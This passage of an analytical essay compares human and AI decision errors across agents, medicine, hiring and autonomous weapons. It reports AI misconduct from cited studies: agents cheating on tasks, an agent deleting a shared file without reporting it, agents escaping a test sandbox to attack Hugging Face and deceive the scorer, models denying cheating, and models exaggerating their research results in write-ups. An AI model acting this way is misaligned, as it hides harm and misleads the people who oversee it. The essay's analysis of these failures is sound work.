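Models differ even more in reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. It averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

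| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are estimates, and the order near the top is uncertain because Faisal reports a margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 from 1.2% to 7.8%. But no such margin could explain the gap between the top and the bottom. "AI cheats" is a fair description of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but GPT-6.2 Astra cheats very rarely. A claim about a single company would also be too broad, since Google's models range from 8% to almost 63%.

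Models also rank differently on different kinds of failure. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in material that an agent reads, a kind of crafted input. Cheating rates also depend on the task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it. Vaid found that agents cheat far more after seeing a teammate get away with it.

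Gray Swan tested no people, so its figures cannot show whether AI cheats more than humans do. The parity argument requires that comparison, made between a particular model and particular people.

### Equal averages, different worst cases

Two systems can do the same harm on average and still differ greatly in the worst case. Suppose a company could use either of two AI agents to manage its files. The first has a 1 in 10 chance each working day of deleting something that costs $1,000 to replace. The second has a 1 in 100,000 chance each working day of deleting a database, which would cost the company $10 million. Both agents have an expected loss of $100 per working day.

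If the company has $5 million in reserve, it can easily absorb the first agent's losses, which come to about $25,000 in a year of 250 working days and could never exceed $250,000. The second agent has a 0.25% chance each year of bankrupting the company. A trial would also favour the wrong agent, because in 1,000 days the first would cause about 100 losses, while the second would have a 99% chance of causing none.

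An insurer that covered thousands of such companies could treat the two agents as equal, because the rare disasters would average out. That stops being true if one fault can make every copy of the second agent delete its database on the same day.

Reports from users suggest that the harm real agents cause varies widely. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the website Reward Hacking in the Wild has published 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving. About 41% involved no real damage, 38% a loss that users could recover from, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. People choose what to post and an AI model sorted the reports, so these shares are not the odds of each outcome. In a serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal,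 about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

People can also make very damaging mistakes. Even if human processes are as uniform as Hill claims, one person at Facebook could still take down several services used around the world. The damage an error can do depends partly on what the decision-maker has access to, which an institution can limit for both people and machines. For example, a fracture program that only writes reports cannot delete a database, however strange its mistakes are.

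### Repair by update and by retraining

Software is usually easier to fix on a large scale than people's behavior. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A company that switches gets the improvement in every copy at once. It would have to retrain 1,000 employees one by one to get the same result, and some would forget or ignore the lesson.

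A new version can also be worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*, 0.367, though it was newer than several Google models that did better.

Updating faster can therefore reduce the average harm but make the worst case worse. Suppose a fault in a program that detects fractures causes it to miss 10 a day across 1,000 hospitals. An update has a 95% chance of removing the fault and a 5% chance of replacing it with one that causes 100 misses a day and takes 30 days to notice. If every hospital installs the update immediately, the expected number of misses over those 30 days is 150, but a bad update would cause 3,000. If ten hospitals try it first, the expected number roughly doubles to 299, because the other 990 still have the old fault, but a bad update would bring the total to only about 327.

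Retraining people is slower than updating a program, but it rarely gives all of them a new fault on the same day. It also can't fix every human fault. A course won't stop a radiologist from getting tired, for example, so the hospital has to change the shifts. But a radiologist who learns of one missed fracture may look more carefully the next morning, whereas a program that doesn't learn from use will miss the same fracture again until someone updates it.

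## Which mistakes get noticed and corrected

A radiologist can learn from a missed fracture, and a company can correct its program, only after somebody notices the miss. The harm a decision-maker does therefore depends on detectability as well as on the error rate. If a decision-maker is wrong with probability *e*, and someone notices each error in time with probability *d*, the rate of uncaught error is:

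*u* = *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose one program is wrong on 2% of X-rays and the hospital catches 90% of its errors. Another program is wrong on only 1%, but the hospital catches half of its errors. Over 10,000 X-rays, the first program makes 200 errors, of which 20 are missed and harm patients. The second makes 100, of which 50 are missed and harm patients, so the less accurate program is safer. The hospital would have to catch 80% of the second program's errors to make it equally safe.

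Catching errors also takes time, and the formula treats every uncaught error as equally harmful. More importantly for the symmetry arguments, *d* depends on the checks around a decision-maker as much as on the decision-maker. The same program can be safe in a hospital that rereads its X-rays and dangerous in one that doesn't. Comparing a radiologist with a program is therefore unfair if only one of them has colleagues and follow-up appointments to catch mistakes.

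Nobody can count uncaught errors, so a short list of known errors may mean good work or poor checking. One way to test the checking is to mix in X-rays with known fractures and see how many of the missed fractures the checkers catch. Another is to compare two reviewers. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, then the second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all errors, there were 60 in total, including 10 that neither reviewer found. This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to overlook the same errors.

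### What makes an error visible

Expressed doubt helps a checker decide where to look for mistakes. Suppose a radiologist says she is unsure about 10% of her X-rays, and those contain 80% of her mistakes. A colleague who rereads only those X-rays could catch up to 80% of her mistakes with a tenth of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence ratings would be much less useful for choosing which answers to check, because they were all at least 90% in Sánchez's test.

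A second opinion reveals an error only if the two readers disagree, so the second reader should not see the first one's answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers often judge the quality of reviewed AI output by how much the reviewers agree. Reviewers who all saw the same AI suggestion may agree because they all accepted the same mistake.

Records let people find errors later. An X-ray stays on file, so another doctor can check it next year, but a doctor who feels a wrist for a break leaves only a note of her conclusion.

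Outcomes can also expose errors, but far more often in some jobs than in others. A patient with a missed fracture will probably come back in pain, but an employer who wrongly rejects an applicant never learns how well she would have worked. A biased hiring process can therefore continue for years, whether a person or a program runs it. In an experiment described in *BiasLab* (2026), people who received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without the AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

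### How automation bias develops

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook problems it fails to report. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. A doctor makes an error of commission by putting a healthy wrist in plaster because the program reported a fracture, and an error of omission by sending a patient home with a broken wrist because the program reported nothing.

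Even a careful person can develop the bias. At first she checks every result, but the program is nearly always right and she has other work to do, so she begins to check less closely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes this to how people divide their attention. Then the program makes a mistake. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), AI errors often look plausible, so nothing prompts her to look harder, and she approves the result. If she never hears about the mistake, she has no reason to check more carefully next time.

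People may therefore check a better program less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update reduces a program's error rate from 5% to 1%, but its reviewers relax and catch 50% of its errors instead of 90%. The rate of uncaught errors stays at 0.5%.

### An experiment with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

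In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how readily people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

About a third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult ChatGPT, which had secret instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random.

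| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot raised their average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and people who faced more wrong answers were not clearly less confident.

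The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the same tempting mistake alone. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, although it includes people who never asked the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points. People with the chatbot still did slightly better overall, with about 51% correct, because its right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. Automation bias alone is therefore not a reason to work without the machine.

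In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, about twice the 20.0% rejected by a group without money or feedback, but they still accepted more than half.

The feedback may have helped more than the money. Beck and colleagues offered bonuses for accuracy in an experiment with 2,784 people and found no consistent effect, though the task was quite different. Participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They let more errors pass when they had to correct any figure they rejected. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A hospital might therefore benefit from having the radiologist who trusts its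 program least check the program's work.

### Whether the bias is as strong at work

Training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 similar members of the public in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better than the public at judging how far to trust the algorithm. Their military training and lessons on AI may explain this, though the experiment cannot prove it. Kahn and colleagues also warn that rejecting an algorithm's correct advice can be as harmful as following its wrong advice.

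An experiment's procedure can also affect how much bias it finds. Participants in the target experiment had to answer before they saw any advice, a method that *Trusting the Tool* lists among those that reduce over-reliance. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people could consult the chatbot before forming any opinion, and those who did may have been the ones who were stuck.

The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how often professionals follow a machine's mistakes. However, *Source-Dependent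 Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists reading mammograms.

Explanations don't reliably reduce over-reliance on AI. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase it, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than solving the problem alone. A program that circles a suspected fracture makes its report quick to check. But a report of "no fracture" has nothing to circle, so this kind of explanation does little to prevent errors of omission.

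### When the checker makes the machine's mistakes

Automation bias weakens a human check because it makes the reviewer's errors depend on the machine's. If two decision-makers have error rates *a* and *b* and an error correlation of *r*, the probability that both are wrong is:

*ab* + *r* × √[*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose a radiologist is wrong about 5% of X-rays and a program is wrong about 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong about 2.5% of the time, and the radiologist catches about 75% of the program's errors instead of 95%, even though neither has become less accurate. The pair still does better than either alone if they settle every disagreement correctly, but a hospital that had assumed independence would have five times as many uncaught errors as it expected.

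A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the correlation between the chatbot's errors and the errors of people who could use it was about 0.4, assuming the chatbot was wrong on half of the puzzles. Shared training or difficult puzzles cannot explain this, because the chatbot's errors were assigned at random. If people had ignored the chatbot, the correlation would have been about zero.

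"A human checks every decision" is therefore a weak answer to doubts about an AI system unless someone has measured how many of the system's errors the human catches. The radiologist's error rate without the program doesn't measure this.

### Running a decision again with one fact changed

Errors are nevertheless much easier to find in AI decisions than in human ones. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision. They accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but an investigator can run it again on the same applicant with one fact changed, such as her sex, and see whether the decision changes. The investigator can also examine the data the algorithm learned from and the outcome it learned to predict. The choice of outcome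 matters because a police force that ranks applicants by how many arrests they will probably make will hire different officers from one that ranks them by how well they will get on with the community.

A hiring manager may lie about why he rejected a woman's application, or may not know why. Even an honest manager cannot reliably say what he would have done if she had been a man. Statistics may not settle the question either. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that has hired ten people in five years for a job where 20 qualifications might matter, which would leave too few similar applicants to compare.

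*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used this method to test four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Changing only the name, to suggest a different race or caste, made little or no difference. But when the models compared two applicants, the order of the résumés affected which one they chose. Order may influence human recruiters too, but they can't be tested in the same way, because they would remember the first comparison when asked to repeat it in reverse.

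Each system needs its own test. *BiasLab* cites an earlier study in which language models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases. A test that changes only one fact can also miss discrimination that works through another. If a program uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a substitute for race, changing only the stated race will not affect its decision.

Kleinberg and colleagues overstate the difficulty of experimenting on human behaviour when they call it impossible. Researchers have sent employers matching applications under different names, and Roy and colleagues cite such experiments that found discrimination in the United States and India. But these experiments are better at revealing a pattern across many employers than at showing why one manager rejected one applicant.

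The advantage of algorithms also depends on institutions. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store their algorithms and training data. They warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Some systems retrain so often that no copy remains of the version that made a particular decision.

### Asking people and asking AI

Without records, an investigator often has to ask people what happened and judge whether they are telling the truth, which people do badly. Bond and DePaulo's review, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges, who had no special training or aids, were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of true statements.

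Suppose one statement in ten is a lie. When a judge with these abilities calls a statement a lie, the probability that it is one rises only from 10% to about 12%. Human errors may still often come to light, since most are honest mistakes and investigators can also check documents. But such a small increase is a good reason not to rely on questioning, and it weakens any claim that people are easier to hold to account because they can explain themselves.

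Asking an AI system about its own behavior is not reliable either. Roy and colleagues found that the models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions, and Constantin describes UK tests in which most of the models would not admit to cheating.

An AI's written report can mislead even when nobody asks about cheating. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way to train AI. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

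The models' write-ups made their results look better than they were. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, so a method could seem to work through luck. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such a system's research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of using it.

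The researchers read transcripts of the models' work and discovered how the models had inflated their scores. In one transcript, Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). Epoch AI's findings show that people can miss a model's errors if they read only its report and not the transcript. Human scientists can also repeat an experiment until they like the result, and they leave no comparable transcript of their thoughts. But Epoch AI did not test people in the same way, so its findings do not show whether people or AI models exaggerate more.

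Transcripts may become a weaker safeguard. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A fixed program for finding fractures is much easier to check, because the hospital can rerun it on last year's X-rays and count how many it misses of the fractures doctors have since found.

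## Weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets on their own. Their mistakes are hard to compare with those of soldiers, because a military seldom learns as much about the people it kills as a hospital does about its patients, whose broken wrists it usually finds out about eventually. Both symmetry arguments still appear in the debate about these weapons.

### Heller's parity argument

Heller (2023), a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics of these weapons compare them with a soldier who does not exist. In one example, children point toy guns at a soldier while their frightened mother looks on. Critics say that a human would see that the children are playing, whereas a machine might shoot. Heller asks readers to imagine that the boys are fifteen, there is fighting all around, and the soldier is a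 terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. This soldier could easily shoot too.

Heller supports the example with laboratory experiments in which people had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun. They mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men. In a similar experiment, American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Heller also cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

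He gave the argument its clearest form in a reply to his critics in May 2025:

1. Autonomous weapons will make mistakes because their training data are poor and tests cannot cover every situation.
2. Soldiers make mistakes because of fear, fatigue and bias, and their training cannot cover every situation either.
3. Poor data and limited testing count against autonomous weapons only if the equivalent problems in soldiers are less serious.
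4. So poor data and limited testing are not enough to rule these weapons out.

Heller's reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, also proposes a rule. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the state shows that the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. His version of the parity argument therefore specifies a task and conditions, as a claim about reliability should.

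He also expects machines to improve faster than soldiers. A machine can train without sleeping, and its training does not need to recreate the fear of death, which exercises for soldiers cannot do realistically. This is a real advantage, but a simulated battle still leaves out whatever its designers did not foresee, including new enemy tactics.

### Whether anyone can make the comparison

Heller's rule requires a figure for soldiers' mistakes. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) doubts that one exists. Statistics on human errors in targeting are lacking, militaries keep much of what they know secret, and governments have not agreed how many errors would be too many.

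The estimates Heller cites break down civilian deaths by cause, but they do not show how often soldiers misidentify people. If soldiers killed 70 civilians by mistake, their error rate depends on whether they carried out 1,000 attacks or 100,000.

Heller answers that psychologists have studied decisions under stress, and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. The psychology experiments show that soldiers are likely to make mistakes, but not how many they make in a real war. Shooting accuracy matters for civilians nearby, but a soldier who shoots accurately can still aim at the wrong person.

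The missing figures do not defeat Heller's position, however, because he puts the burden of proof on the state. A state that cannot show how often its soldiers err cannot show that its weapon errs no more often than they do. Applied strictly, his rule would forbid many of the uses that Bo worries about, at least until militaries measure their own mistakes.

The figures for machines are poor too. Schwarz and Renic, who study the ethics of war, point out that developers often train and test autonomous systems on limited, synthetic or inappropriate data. They also object to Heller's use of a company's claim that its software recognised objects with 94.78% accuracy, and of a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls with "nearly 95% certainty". In reply, Heller accepts that readers should take corporate claims "with a large grain of salt".

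Even a true accuracy figure of 95% would mean little unless we knew where the weapon was used. Suppose a weapon classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. In a street with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it would mark about 9 or 10 fighters and 50 civilians as targets, so more than four in five of its targets would be civilians. Among 90 warships and 10 civilian ships, it would mark about 85 or 86 warships and probably at most one civilian ship. A soldier with the same accuracy would do just as badly in the street. Because the results depend on the setting, Heller is right to compare soldiers and weapons one situation at a time.

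Bo also objects that comparing humans with machines is misleading, because most military AI works with people. She cites reports about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as targets. One source told the magazine +972 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, the magazine also reported that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If 100 names on a list of 1,000 were wrong and all 100 belonged to men, checking the target's sex would catch none of the errors.

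Heller replies that some states will use autonomous weapons simply to replace soldiers, and gives Ukraine as an example. Where people and AI do work together, he says, automation bias is harmful only if the AI's advice is wrong. If the advice is right, the danger is that a person will ignore it. That is true, but somebody has to work out whether the advice is right, and a reviewer who approves everything in 20 seconds cannot do that.

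### Whether the law of war requires human judgment

The principle of *distinction* requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. The principle of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Bo argues that both require judging context as well as recognizing objects. Schwarz and Renic add that the law was written for human beings, with their abilities and limits in mind.

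Heller answers that much of the law depends on what a soldier can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he doesn't intend to fight, and he stops being one when he raises his hands to surrender. Telling a tank from a pickup truck is the same task for a person and a machine. Heller accepts that some cases, such as the boys with toy guns, require judging more than what can be seen.

Heller's answer works better for distinction than for proportionality. No picture shows how many civilian deaths would be excessive for the destruction of a bridge. Heller agrees that such judgments depend heavily on context, but says that they are often so subjective that people make them badly too. He also expects precise weapons to make these judgments easier by endangering fewer bystanders, but precision will not protect bystanders if the weapon aims at them.

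Schwarz and Renic believe that only a human being can understand what it means to kill, and that a machine without this understanding should not choose whom to kill. Their objection would hold however few errors the machine made. Amodei, by contrast, objected that today's AI is not reliable enough for the job, a problem that better AI could fix.

Heller asks what follows if autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Opponents who would then allow the weapons already agree with his rule and dispute only the facts. The others have to accept more civilian deaths so that a human makes each decision. Schwarz and Renic make a factual objection, that the weapons would probably make war worse, but they also say that the difference between people and machines matters in itself. This second reason resembles Susienka's argument about judges, but it is weaker in war because many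 civilians would presumably rather survive a machine's decision than die by a human's.

Other writers question whether a soldier's limits are always defects. Salinas (2024), in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, argues that fear, fatigue and stress also restrain violence. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises the possibility that machines that strictly follow the law could conflict with its humanitarian spirit, since the law often permits a soldier to kill someone he might choose to spare.

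Heller replies that compassion cannot prevent a mistaken killing, because the soldier does not know that he is making a mistake. Soldiers can refuse an order to murder civilians, but many have obeyed. Engineers might be able to program a weapon to reject such an order. That safeguard would depend on how well the weapon could recognise civilians, and a government that wanted a massacre could order weapons built without it.

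The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that if machines replace soldiers and fewer people die, democracies may go to war more readily. Suppose a typical war kills 1,000 civilians when soldiers fight it and 600 when machines do. If the machines lead a country to fight two wars instead of one, civilian deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,200. Comparing error rates in each attack would miss this increase. Heller notes that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect. This is another parity argument, but it gives no reason to welcome another weapon with that effect.

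### Trusting the military's approval

Heller wants humans to exercise their judgment before the battle, when they choose the targets and certify that a weapon can do the job. They would be rested, unafraid and able to take their time. But they would be deciding without having seen the street where the weapon would be used, and a mistake could affect every copy of it. Under the treaty rule Heller cites, the state that wants the weapon must itself review whether using it would be lawful. His proposal therefore works only if a military's approval is good evidence that a weapon is reliable, and the builder argument depends on the same assumption.

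Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, makes that argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Critics had warned that autonomous weapons could make a standoff between countries more likely to end in war. Bogosian replies that if militaries judge machines competent enough to replace people in battlefield decisions, the machines will probably be "at least as good at avoiding errors".

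A military wants more from a weapon than accuracy, so it might replace soldiers who misidentify 4% of their targets with a machine that misidentifies 6%, if the machine reacts faster and none of the military's own soldiers die. That decision could be reasonable for the military but bad for civilians. A weapon with a low average error rate could also be dangerous in a standoff, because a single false alarm shared by every copy of it could start a war.

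The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* rests its case on rules that US forces already follow. A commander can set one of three levels of permission to fire:

- *Weapons hold* allows it only in self-defence or under a specific order.
- *Weapons tight* allows it only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free* allows it at anything not positively identified as friendly.

The essay proposes applying the same levels to autonomous weapons. It would allow permissive levels in the Taiwan Strait, where it says few civilian ships are likely during a war, but require weapons hold in the middle of Tehran, with a human authorising each attack. It says the objection that commanders cannot be trusted with this "proves too much", because Americans already trust the same commanders to set the same levels for soldiers.

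The essay is right that the amount of freedom should depend on the setting, as the example of the street and the ships shows. But an order of "weapons tight" is only as safe as whoever identifies the targets. A commander may have watched gun crews identify targets for twenty years and a new machine for only a month, so someone can trust her judgment of the battlefield without trusting her judgment of the machine. Requiring a human to authorise each attack in Tehran would also achieve little if that person had only 20 seconds to decide.

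The value of a military's approval depends on what the military can learn from tests and from war. A weapon that is wrong 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a mistake, so a clean record in 300 tests would be impressive. But that record would apply only to the test conditions, which an enemy has every reason to change. Fighters can hide, wear civilian clothes, learn which signals the weapon looks for, or feed it false ones. In August 2026 the head of US Special Operations Command warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). Soldiers can be tricked too, but one trick will not usually fool all of them at once.

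War also provides little feedback about wrongful deaths. The victim cannot explain that he was a farmer, and the people who could may have no way to reach the military that killed him. Suppose an army kills 1,000 people, of whom 100 are civilians, and learns about only 20 of those civilians. It will believe it was wrong 2% of the time when the true figure is 10%. It could then approve a worse weapon in good faith. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to correct the figure.

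An army learns quickly when a weapon fires on its own troops or fails to stop an incoming missile, and it has strong reasons to fix both faults. Its approval of a weapon is therefore better evidence that the weapon is effective and safe for its own side than that it will spare civilians. Bogosian expects ethics panels and international watchdogs to make the testing of such weapons unusually strict. They could help reduce errors that harm civilians, provided that militaries let them see the results.

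### Who answers for a wrongful killing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued, in a passage Heller quotes, that using such weapons is unethical "unless someone can be held responsible for the decisions they make". A machine cannot stand trial, and the commander who sent it and the programmer may both have been unable to predict what it would do. Philosophers and lawyers call this a *responsibility gap* or an accountability gap.

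Bogosian replies that militaries already spread responsibility among many people. In an artillery attack, an observer requests fire, a separate centre checks the coordinates for danger to civilians and friendly troops, and gun crews carry out the order. When innocent people die, the commander who set bad procedures often gets the blame, and Bogosian thinks an engineer or programmer who set bad procedures for a machine would too.

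Heller gives an example in which this would work. An autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about this weakness, but the programmer had seen it in tests and could be guilty of a war crime. If the programmer hadn't known either, nobody would be guilty. Heller points out that the law treats soldiers the same way. A soldier who destroys an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has committed no war crime, however careless he was.

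Heller concludes that the responsibility gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that exists with soldiers. Which gap is larger can depend on whether one measures the number or the share of wrongful deaths for which nobody answers. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 people and somebody answers for 10 of the deaths, while machines would wrongly kill 50 people and nobody would answer for any. With machines, the number falls from 90 to 50, but the share rises from 90% to 100%. Heller would prefer the machines, but someone who thinks, like Sparrow, that a person must be responsible for every decision to kill could not accept them.

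Bo accepts that the law already fails to hold people to account, but she doesn't accept that this is inevitable. She cites legal scholars who describe how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved blames someone else's estimate or intelligence. Using AI would add more people to those involved. Here the parity argument can support legal reform for both soldiers and machines, since a gap in the law for soldiers is a poor reason to leave one for machines.

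She also warns that blame may land on the wrong person. As automatic systems took over more of the flying, pilots continued to be held responsible for accidents. Bogosian's answer is sound for a fault that a careful engineer would have found. It is less convincing for behaviour nobody could have foreseen, because blaming an engineer for that satisfies the demand for a responsible person without making anyone more careful. A military could reduce the problem if, before using a weapon, it named a person who must answer for whatever the weapon does. The American Mind's proposal would do something close to this, since it would be clear who was responsible for granting each level of permission.

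### Separating machine errors from institutional errors

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed people familiar with it. Schuler (2026) describes their accounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

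An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot for intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer in the military's usual format for intelligence. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

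No official has confirmed this account. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The claim that the episode nearly caused a war is one person's opinion.

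If the account is accurate, the chatbot gave a wrong answer about the cargo, and the military made a separate error by letting that answer circulate in a format that made it look like ordinary intelligence, so readers had less reason to doubt it. CNN reported that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking what AI produces. Someone who distrusts the chatbot has reason to distrust the step where nobody checked its answer, but not every intelligence officer.

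The military also caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, which counts in its favour. But officials may have checked the report again only because so much was at stake. They might never have rechecked a false report about something less dramatic.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, made a qualified parity argument to Keating. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she said, referring to officers who did not ask where their data came from or warn colleagues about the uncertainty. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

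The evidence about AI is weaker in the case of Minab, an Iranian town where a US strike hit an elementary school on the first day of the war. Keating reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and that outdated data were the likely cause. He writes that there are "ongoing questions" about the role of Maven, the Palantir software that the Pentagon uses for command and targeting. Bloomberg reported that the school was among 1,000 targets struck that day in a barrage that Maven made possible. These reports don't establish that Maven chose the school or that a human planner would have left it off the list.

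If outdated data were the cause, a careful officer using the same data could have made the same mistake. The main failure would then belong to whoever should have kept the data up to date, and replacing the software with people would not have prevented it. Software could still have contributed by making it possible to strike so many targets at once. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, or a day's work for about 60 people. Schwarz and Renic mention a report of officers approving as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

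Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. That is a sensible precaution whatever happened in Minab, so it is not evidence that the software was at fault.

An older mistake involved no AI. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

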